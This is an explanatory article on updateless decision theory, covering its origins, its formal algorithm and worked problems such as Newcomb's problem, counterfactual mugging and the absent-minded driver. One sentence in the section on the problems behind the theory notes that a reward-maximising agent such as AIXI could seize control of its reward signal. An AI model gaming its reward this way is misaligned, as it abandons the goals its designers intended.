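# Updateless decision theory and its account of what an agent "could" do

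## Decisions, predictions and updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT asks which plan for responding to observations looked best before it observed anything, then carries out the part that applies to what it has observed. It does so even when the observation shows that this step, taken by itself, will leave it worse off.

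Two older theories dominate the field. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the news of performing it would be. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents look for the best action given what they believe now, while a UDT agent looks for the best policy given what it believed at the start.

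### Expected utility and two readings of "if"

All three theories use the same basic quantity. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s)

The sum is over states of the world, s, exactly one of which must hold. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

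The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Any sensible theory therefore lets the probability of a state depend on the act, and CDT and EDT differ in the kind of dependence they use.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a), which measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state. CDT uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent acted that way, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this distinction in 1978, working from a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. The distinction makes no difference for the student, because studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one.

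The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose a medical condition also makes people enjoy a harmless habit. Learning that one has the habit is bad news, so under a simple version of EDT, people should give it up, even though doing so does not cure the condition. David Lewis called this an irrational policy of "managing the news". Ellery Eells replied that an agent who knows its own motives well enough will mostly avoid the problem, because it has already learned the bad news from its inclination towards the habit, and the act adds none.

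### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor, which the literature on UDT calls Omega, has already forecast the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

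| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is simply dollars. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

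It takes one box. A CDT agent notes that Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, and that nothing it does now can alter that. It has some probability q that the million is there, and q is the same for both acts:

- One-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

So it takes both. Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q, and Omega's accuracy never enters the comparison. (EDT does not need anything like 99% either. With these payoffs one-boxing wins as soon as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.)

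The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Omega's game rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer gets the better situation but then passes up $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory position, on which a rational person who expects the game should cultivate a disposition to one-box because it will prompt the favourable prediction, even though actually one-boxing is still irrational.

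That position is consistent, but it implies that a CDT agent has reason, beforehand, to turn itself into an agent that will not follow CDT. With the figures above, an agent that learns of the game before Omega makes its forecast expects $990,000 if it can bind itself to taking one box and $11,000 if it cannot. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a device that forces it to take one box.

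### Updating, policies and plans that come apart

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before taking an observation into account. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and one toss lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Almost everyone assumes that a rational agent should update this way and then use the new probabilities to choose.

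A policy is a mapping that gives an action for every observation the agent might receive. "Take the umbrella if the sky is cloudy, leave it if the sky is clear" is a policy, and with two observations and two actions there are four of them. In ordinary cases it makes no difference whether the agent updates and then picks an action, or picks a policy from the prior and then follows it. The expected utility of a policy π breaks up into one term for each observation o:

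EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) given o)

The policy's action under a clear sky does not affect the term for a cloudy one. The agent can therefore maximise each term separately, which is the same as updating on the sky and then choosing.

The separation fails when the action that an agent would take after one observation affects something outside that term, such as how likely the observation is or what the agent gets after a different observation. This can happen whenever somebody else anticipates the agent's response. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the policy-chooser has the advantage in such cases because it can always imitate an agent that updates, if that is the best policy, whereas the updating agent cannot always imitate the policy-chooser.

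Updating in these cases leads to dynamic inconsistency, which LessWrong's *Dynamic inconsistency* defines as a disagreement between an agent's earlier and later selves about what the later self should do. For example, Alice has good reason to warn Bob that she will retaliate if he steals from her, but once he has stolen something small, retaliating only makes her worse off. Before the theft, she would want to bind herself to carry out the threat, but afterwards she would want to be released from it.

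Philosophers and economists know another form of the problem, which arises instead because preferences shift as a reward gets close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more small indulgence. Similarly, someone may be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but much prefer the $200 when both dates are a year further off. These reversals don't occur under exponential discounting, where a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each week of delay.

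It does not help Alice, whose tastes are the same before and after the theft. She has only learned something and dropped the possibilities it rules out. UDT addresses this second form. According to LessWrong, both CDT and EDT agents show it in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which Omega asks for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent. A UDT agent doesn't need a device to bind it, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act.

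### Agents as programs

To make exact claims about predictors, work on UDT simplifies the agent to a deterministic program, meaning one that always returns the same output for the same input. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision.

The agent's situation is a program too. This world program calls S one or more times, uses what S returns, and ends with a result to which the agent assigns a utility. If the agent does not know which situation it is in, it can have a prior over several world programs.

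Omega then becomes an ordinary part of the world program. The simplest way to predict what S will return on input X is to run S on X. Two pocket calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56 without exchanging any signal, because both displays depend on the same mathematical fact. In the same way, the agent's choice and Omega's forecast can be two evaluations of one function. Omega does not have to run the agent's own code. Dai points out that a choice of output for S has consequences for any program logically related to S, such as a differently written routine that always gives the same answer, or one that returns only the first bit of it. A predictor might also prove a theorem about the output from the source code.

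In Newcomb's problem, an agent that considers what follows from S returning "one box" has to suppose that Omega's run of S also returned "one box", and so that the million is there. The agent is evaluating the output of a computation that ran in Omega's forecast as well as in its own head, so nothing has to travel back in time. CDT does not allow this step. In the usual formal version of CDT, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent cuts the link between the act and its causes, sets the act to each possible value in turn, and follows the effects forward. Omega's earlier run of the same code is not among the effects, so it stays as it was, and the agent ends up weighing combinations that cannot occur if the predictor is perfect.

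This simplification makes it unclear what else the agent "could" do. A deterministic program returns exactly one output on a given input, and which output it returns is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8. EDT already faces this problem. If a description of the world is complete enough to imply that the agent will not do a, then P(a) is zero, and the formula for P(s | a) divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein are not satisfied with the obvious fix, which is to make the agent artificially uncertain about its own act. The problem is more acute for UDT, which requires working out what would follow if a particular computation had an output that it does not have.

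UDT also makes more mundane idealisations. Real situations do not come as programs with the calls to the agent marked, and somebody has to specify which outputs count as available actions and what counts as an observation. Most work on UDT takes all of this as given.

### Proof, consistency, soundness and "if"

When the agent and the world are both programs, the agent can use logic for some of what older theories do with probability. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev proposes an agent that looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent returns A, the utility is U".

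A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a machine can check this. The system "proves" a sentence if some proof ends with that sentence. The most important system here is Peano arithmetic, the standard one for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Peano arithmetic can also express claims about programs, such as "this program returns 1", because numbers can encode source code and the steps of a computation.

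A system is consistent if there is no sentence such that the system proves both it and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, every sentence whatever is derivable in it. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" and get no contradiction, even though the new axiom is false. (Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's result, concerns which sentences of the form "if this is provable, it is true" a system can prove.)

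For an ordinary program that eventually stops, consistency and soundness nearly coincide. Peano arithmetic can prove the program's real output by tracing the run step by step, so it would contradict itself if it also proved a wrong output. The two properties can differ when a program consults something the system cannot trace. In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent consults an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. Slepnev first wrote that a certain false theorem about the agent would make the system inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected.

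In the logic that these systems use, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Logicians call this the material conditional, and it means the same as "either P is false, or Q is true".

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The last two rows look odd, but there is a good reason for them. "If it's a square, it has four sides" should be true of any figure, including a triangle, which is not a square and does not have four sides. The convention does little harm in mathematics but often sounds wrong in everyday talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". As a material conditional, this is true of every wire that nobody touches, live or dead. On Stalnaker's rival account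 (1968), it is true if the person gets a shock in the situation most like the actual one in which they touch the wire.

An action that a deterministic agent does not take is like the untouched wire. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then "if the agent returns 2, the utility is 1,000" and "if the agent returns 2, the utility is a billion" are both true, because the agent does not return 2. If Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent does not return 2, it can also prove both sentences.

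## How the theory arose

### Copied people and possible worlds, 1997–2006

UDT grew out of a puzzle about copied people. In September 1997 Dai, a newcomer to the Extropians mailing list on future technology, described an experiment in which a subject takes a sleeping pill and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the subject and wakes both in identical rooms. The puzzle is what probability someone who wakes up should give to being the clone. The set-up appears in *Re: copying related probability question* (Yudkowsky 1997), a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong.

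One can keep the probability of heads at 1/2 and divide it equally between the original and the clone, which gives 1/4. Or one can treat the three people who might be waking up (the original after tails, the original after heads, the clone after heads) as equally likely, which gives 1/3 and raises the probability of heads to 2/3 merely because the subject has woken up. Dai leaned towards answers that favour heads in this way and defended them in a follow-up of 22 September 1997, partly by asking which bets the subject ought to accept.

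The next day Dai agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the puzzle was close to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity probably has a limited future. A notorious difficulty with that argument is choosing the reference class, the set of beings one should count as people in one's own position. Dai liked the copying problem because its reference class is obvious, namely one's potential clones.

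In January 1998 Dai started the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) suggested discussing what prior one should have for the universe one is in, and whether, before observing anything, one should expect it to contain many observers.

Three years later, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) proposed doing without the reference class. Dai imagined an oracle, a program with no consciousness that answers questions so as to promote some goal, such as social welfare. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. It then works out what would happen if all of them gave a particular answer, and gives the answer with the best results, without having to work out which instance it probably is. In 2009 Dai thought this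 proposal already contained the essential idea of UDT, but said it had not been taken far at the time, partly because Dai wasn't interested in AI and partly because Dai believed an AI ought to come up with such ideas by itself.

Dai had not settled on this approach, though. In June 2002 Dai attacked the self-sampling assumption, the rule that observers should reason as if they were random members of their reference class, but soon withdrew the attack. Dai (2002) explained the mistake with an example involving two copies of a subject, A and B. Each copy chooses option 1 or 2, and the subject receives both resulting prizes. A's choice decides between a good television and a worse one, and B's decides between a stereo and a good television. If both choose 1, the subject gets a television and a stereo, but if both choose 2, the subject gets two televisions. The value of one copy's choice therefore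 depends on what the other does, and Dai concluded that the problem needs game theory even though the copies have the same preferences.

Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists two more steps, both from 2006. In March Dai sent the everything-list an email titled "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", and later called it a "proto-UDT". In May Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, a book that includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent should forgo $1,000 even when it can work out that the large box is empty.

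### Timeless and updateless, 2009

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009, and most of the later discussion took place there. By then he had his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but was withholding the details for a possible PhD thesis. He also used the problem as a test for would-be AI researchers, telling them it had a solution and asking them to find it.

On 19 March Vladimir Nesov posted counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which Omega asks an agent for money after an unlucky coin toss. If the toss had been lucky, Omega would have given a large prize to an agent disposed to pay. Nesov built the case to show where an agent does better by not updating. He saw little new in the idea, which he regarded as ordinary expected-utility maximisation applied to a whole strategy. Drescher later judged the case simpler than the one in *Good and Real*, since it uses one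 simulation instead of two and Omega tells the agent outright how the coin landed.

Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, followed on 13 August. Dai began by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon, then offered a synthesis of ideas from the forum with some of his own. The post combined the proposals that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a computation and that it should keep using its original probabilities whatever input it receives.

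Yudkowsky first congratulated Dai on the idea about computations, which he called the key insight behind TDT. This surprised Dai, who had reached the idea by reasoning that if all mathematical structures exist, a decision can only have logical consequences. Yudkowsky added that he still did not know how to handle counterfactual mugging. Dai asked whether he had read the part about not updating, which Yudkowsky had skipped. Yudkowsky then congratulated Dai again, this time for perhaps solving a problem that TDT had left open.

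Dai credited Nesov with that solution and claimed only to have understood it and put it more clearly. Another commenter reported finding the same rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up, partly because the rule assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, and therefore of every other run of that computation. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and adds nodes for the results of computations that it does not yet know. Yudkowsky defends these nodes with the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, set to the same multiplication. Someone who knows the complete starting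 state of both calculators, but not the product, can learn what the one on Venus displays by looking at the one on Mars, and an ordinary causal graph has no remaining common cause to explain this. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node for its own output to that act and follows the arrows forward, which in Newcomb's problem lead to the contents of the opaque box. But it does so after updating on what it has seen. Once the coin in counterfactual mugging has gone against it, it ignores the other outcome and refuses to pay, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. Nesov therefore held that a TDT agent would want to modify itself, just as a CDT agent would before facing Newcomb's problem.

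The word "updateless" came to mark this difference. Yudkowsky used it for Dai's theory in comments on Dai's post, and his summary refers to the "updateless decision theory" of Nesov and Dai. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Nesov proposed keeping the names apart. UDT would mean choosing a whole policy, and TDT would be one of the theories that choose an action within each state of knowledge. (Dai's algorithm of 2009 did not quite fit, because it picked a single output for the input at hand. Dai changed this in February 2010.)

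Nesov thought that such a broad definition of UDT was nearly vacuous, because an agent following it would almost by definition never want to modify itself, and the definition gives no method for finding the strategy. Yudkowsky thought more highly of Dai's version because an agent can use it to make the right decision when the choice arises, without first having fixed its whole strategy from some privileged position.

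Another difference, in Dai's view, was that TDT computes what would follow from an act by altering a causal graph, whereas Dai's agent would provisionally assume that its program is equivalent to a given strategy and recompute its expectations. Dai called the two approaches "causal" and "evidential" and asked what the graph added. In reply, Yudkowsky wondered whether the difference would disappear once the agent stopped updating.

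Drescher raised a more basic objection. Two-boxers deny that an agent may reason from "I take both boxes" to "so did the simulation of me". A theorist who draws a single node that feeds both choices assumes the disputed inference without arguing for it. This matters most when the agent and the predictor run programs that are only roughly alike, because the theorist then has to decide whether they share a node. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no complete method for drawing such graphs, especially when computations reason about one another without simulating each other exactly. UDT avoids the graphs, but the same connections then have to come from Dai's mathematical intuition, the unspecified source of beliefs about logical consequences.

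Yudkowsky published a full account of TDT, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010. He reports that TDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and agrees with CDT in Solomon's problem, where an act is a sign of something bad that it does not cause. Under TDT, like-minded agents also cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

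### The problems behind the theory

Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (June 2012) gives ten problems that had motivated the 2009 version. Most of them are older concerns from the mailing lists. Counterfactual mugging is not among the ten, although it was the first worked example in the 2009 post.

Two of the ten are about copying and self-location. Dai names Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a subject who may wake more than once without remembering the earlier awakenings, and indexical uncertainty in general. An agent has indexical uncertainty when it knows what the world is like but not who, where or when it is in it. A theory that covers such cases must specify what an agent should do when several indistinguishable instances of it are about to act. The 2001 oracle had already suggested evaluating the answer that all the instances give.

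Another group comes from the idea that all possible worlds exist, whether as mathematical structures or as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If everything possible happens somewhere, it is hard to see what a decision changes. Before UDT, Dai had considered the view that nobody can alter the quantum wavefunction, which completely describes all the branches, and that a person's decisions select the branch in which their consciousness continues. The list includes quantum immortality, which follows naturally from that view and is the idea that people should expect to survive because some branch always contains a survivor. It also includes the more general question of what decisions are and which consequences count. A theory needs an account of consequences that still makes sense when the set of worlds is fixed. Dai's answer was that the wavefunction can depend logically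 on what the agent decides.

A commenter objected that quantum immortality does not call for UDT, because once a person has settled how much they value each branch, CDT and EDT will recommend the same acts as UDT unless there is some other complication. That seems right about the recommendations. Dai replied that UDT had helped explain how a wavefunction could depend on a decision at all, which Dai had previously found unclear.

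Dai also wanted agents that care about the external world. AIXI, the usual mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, maximises a reward signal that arrives with its sensory inputs. Such an agent could get just as much reward by seizing control of the signal (wireheading). Its formal model also places the agent outside the world it acts on. To avoid both problems, a theory has to attach utilities to what happens in the world and represent the agent as part of that world, as Dai's world programs do.

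The list also includes logical uncertainty. Dai's example is a Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai asked how something like it could make reasonable decisions that depend on whether P = NP, an open question about whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. This requires degrees of belief in mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The list also includes uncertainty about hypercomputation, which covers processes that no ordinary computer could carry out. An agent whose prior covers only computable worlds has ruled out such processes from the start. The 2009 theory made room for these problems more than it solved them, and Dai left a placeholder for mathematical intuition where a solution was missing.

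The last two problems on the list are Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, the agent's choice is correlated with someone else's but doesn't cause it, so a decision theory has to consider logical connections between choices as well as physical ones.

Another commenter saw no need for philosophy, because an engineer can treat two identical controllers, each moving a robot arm, as one controller wired to two arms without changing the mathematics. Dai answered that the interest had been mostly philosophical from the start. Dai had no interest in AI when writing the 1997 post on copying, the first link in the list, and wanted to know how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

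### The absent-minded driver

According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai took up a puzzle about imperfect recall on 16 September 2009, a month after the first UDT post. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced it in 1997 in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In the puzzle, the plan an agent makes in advance seems to conflict with what the agent calculates on the spot, even though there is no predictor or copying machine.

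A driver sets off for home along a road with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere bad and is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one, they won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who never turns off gets 1. It is better to randomise. Let p be the probability of driving on at any exit. The driver gets home by driving on once and then turning off, with probability p(1 − p), and misses both exits with probability p². The value of the plan is

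V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, and the best plan is worth 4/3.

Now the driver arrives at an exit and thinks again. With p = 2/3, every trip reaches the first exit and two trips in three reach the second. Out of every five arrivals, three are at the first exit, so the probability of being there now is 3/5. From the first exit, a given p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. The driver adds these up:

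3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 at every exit gets V(1/3) = 1, no more than by never turning off. Repeating the calculation does not solve the problem. A driver who expects to drive on with probability 1/3 should put the chance of being at the first exit at 3/4, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2. Further rounds settle at p = 4/9, where the plan is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3. The driver's preferences have not changed, and the driver always knew they would reach an exit.

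Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the second calculation misdescribes the choice. At an exit the driver decides only what to do at that exit. The calculation lets p govern both exits when the driver is at the first, yet it keeps the figure of 3/5, which depends on the driver's using 2/3. They hold behaviour at the other exit fixed at 2/3. From the first exit, driving on then leads home with probability 1/3 and past both exits with probability 2/3, so it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The sum becomes

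3/5 × 2p + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6

The p cancels out, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. No other value passes this test. A driver who expects to use a value below 2/3 at the other exit does best to drive on for certain at this one, and a driver who expects to use a higher value does best to turn off for certain.

An updating driver can therefore keep to the plan, so the case supports UDT less strongly than counterfactual mugging does. Still, every p looks equally good at the exit, and only the earlier plan singles out 2/3. A UDT driver does not need the figure of 3/5. Both exits supply the same input, so one output, "drive on with probability p", applies at both. The driver picks the p that maximises 4p − 3p².

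In November 2009 Dai connected the puzzle with work by the economist Paolo Ghirardato, who had found axioms that hold exactly when an agent's choices over time amount to maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating. Dai pointed out that the absent-minded driver and counterfactual mugging both violate one of these axioms, and took this as a reason to look for an alternative to updating.

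## The 2009 algorithm

In August 2009, Dai published an alternative to updating that fits in one formula, although one part of the formula is a black box. Dai later called this version UDT1 to distinguish it from UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once.

### What an output can affect

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks how an agent that can read its own source code S should choose its output Y on input X. Running S would reveal what S returns, but that doesn't help someone who is still working out what S should be. Dai therefore compares what would follow if S returned Y on input X with what would follow if it returned Z.

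Some of the consequences are computational. Any program that calls S on X will get Y instead of Z, and someone who knows the rest of the program can work out how this changes what it does next. For example, a program that doubles whatever S returns and then subtracts 3 will end with 7 if S returns 5, and with 9 if S returns 6.

Logical consequences are a wider class because they include effects on programs that never call S. If a second program does the same arithmetic but calls S′, a differently written equivalent of S, it also ends with 9 when S returns 6. If S′ instead agrees with S only on some inputs, S's output on X affects the second program only when X is one of those inputs.

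This approach treats the universe as a world program, so an agent that cares about what happens in the universe cares about how that program runs. The agent looks for the places where its output on input X affects the run, and returns the output that leads to the best run.

### The rule

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the algorithm more formally. Besides the sets of possible inputs and outputs, a designer has to supply four things:

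- a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on
- for each program, the execution histories it might produce (an execution history is a full record of one run)
- a utility function U, which gives a number to every combination E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of one history per program
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X

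For any given X and Y, the values of M over all the combinations E add up to 1. When the agent receives X, it computes for every possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum is over all E. It returns the Y with the highest total.

The formula has no separate term for the prior. Dai puts it inside U. If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in the others, U breaks up into a weighted sum:

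U(E) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + …

The weights p1, p2 and so on add up to 1 and serve as the agent's probabilities for which program is its universe. M then handles only mathematical uncertainty about how each program would run.

These weights do not depend on X. The input determines which output the agent is choosing, and M accounts for where that output goes, but the agent never replaces p1 with the probability of P1 given X, which an updating agent would do first.

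Dai's general form also allows preferences that no weighted sum of separate utilities for each world can represent. For example, someone might want a manuscript to survive in at least one of two worlds and not care which. The value of saving it in one world then depends on whether it survives in the other.

McAllister notes that M does not need the source code of the world programs, although Dai generally assumes M has it. M only needs to know enough about the programs to assign the probabilities. For simplicity, Dai describes a brute-force search through every output, but expects a practical agent to find the best one by some cleverer method.

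For every output that S does not return, M has to assess a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if S did return it. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how M should do this.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is the thought experiment from Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which the agent knows to be honest, says that it tossed a fair coin and the agent lost, then asks for $100. Had the agent won the toss, Omega would have given it $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay after losing. The agent loses on tails in Nesov's version, but the discussion below follows Dai in using heads.

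Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand that penalises refusal. It will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that, on the many-worlds view, the toss has the same result in nearly all branches, so the agent cannot justify paying on the grounds that many of its counterparts receive the prize.

Dai's world program starts the agent with a balance of $100. In outline it is

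```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads and S("heads") is "pay":
        subtract 100
    if coin is tails and Predict(S, "heads") is "pay":
        add 10,000
```

After tails the program does not call S directly. It calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on the input "heads". The prior gives each side of the coin a weight of 1/2. If Omega predicts perfectly and utility is simply dollars, the results are

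| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT1 therefore pays. The gap between the two averages is $4,950, the same as the expected gain in Nesov's original calculation.

Paying can be the better choice even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Dai leaves the prediction routine unwritten and says that the agent must look inside it and judge how accurate it is. Let a be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if S returns "pay", and b the probability that it does so if S returns "refuse". Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than one percentage point.

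An agent that updates on heads stops considering the tails case. It would have $0 if it paid and $100 if it refused, so it refuses. Because Omega can foresee this, the agent gets no prize after tails, and its average balance over the two outcomes is $100.

UDT1 pays because it keeps the original weights and also counts the logical consequences of its output. Keeping the tails case in the calculation is not enough on its own. If an agent never updates but, like a CDT agent, treats Omega's forecast as unaffected by its output, then a equals b and paying lowers its average by $50.

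The result also depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, an equally trustworthy being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability p to No-mega's world and 1 − p to Omega's. Paying gains $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and refusing gains $10,000 × p, so UDT1 pays only if p is below about 33%. It makes this calculation even after meeting Omega, because No-mega predicts the same output of S that Omega does.

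This struck some readers as wrong, since someone who has met Omega seems to have no reason to worry about No-mega. One commenter traced this objection to the mistaken assumption that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists. Another argued that a third being, which rewards people who would pay, is about as likely as No-mega. If so, the two roughly cancel, and the agent can again consider Omega alone. That is plausible, but it depends on the prior, which UDT1 does not specify.

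### Why leaving out updating usually changes nothing

Dai's second example shows that an agent can respond to evidence in the usual way even though it keeps its original weights whatever it sees. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of colours so far as input and gives a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so scores are never above zero and a confident mistake gets a very low score. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the draws, and all 10! orders (about 3.6 million) have equal weight.

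Take the input "one red ball so far". Half of the orders begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. The answer q therefore contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

to the average score. Orders that begin with a white ball never produce this input, and the agent's answers to other inputs have their own terms, which do not contain q. The bracket is highest at q = 4/9, which is the proportion of red balls among the nine that remain.

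An updating agent would discard the orders that begin with white, rescale the probabilities of the rest and maximise the bracketed expression alone. It would also arrive at 4/9, since multiplying the expression by 1/2 does not change where its maximum lies.

Dai prints a sample run in which the balls are red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The best answer at each step is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which gives 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 3/6, 2/5, 1/4 and then 0 three times, for a total score of about −7.98. The total is the same for every order because these answers assign equal probability to all 252 possible colour sequences. An agent that always answered 1/2 would score −10. According to Dai, S could deduce this rule, or approximate it by generating many random functions from histories to answers and keeping one with a high average score.

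The same reasoning works whenever the value of a policy splits into one term for each observation. UDT1 varies only its output on X, so the terms for all other inputs add up to a constant, C. If P(X) is the prior probability of receiving X, then

EU_X(Y) = P(X) × EU(Y given X) + C

As long as P(X) is above zero, multiplying by it and adding C does not change the ranking of outputs, so UDT1 and an updating agent make the same choice. Dai makes a similar point, that the agent can ignore programs that never call it with X and do not depend logically on its output, without having to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the others.

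When a world supplies several inputs in turn, as the urn does, the utility must also be a sum with one term for each input. Logarithmic scores add up in this way. Without such a sum, an updating agent can often still find the best plan by a longer method. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) points out that a player who never forgets anything can work backwards from the last move, provided that the game is finite and nobody in it predicts the player.

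Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition that the output on X must not change the utility in worlds where S receives a different input. The coin is fair whatever the agent does, but the balance after tails depends on what S returns on "heads". The tails part of the total, which should have been constant, is 5,050 if S pays and 50 if it refuses. An updating agent looks only at the heads part, which is 0 if S pays and 50 if it refuses.

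In Parfit's hitchhiker, which AlephNeil also discusses, the agent's output affects how likely it is to receive its input. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver predicts they will pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 10, paying costs 1, and staying in the desert is worth 0. Once in town, an updating agent compares 10 for refusing with 9 for paying, and keeps its money. Calculated from the prior, paying is worth 9 and refusing is worth 0, because an agent that would refuse never reaches the town.

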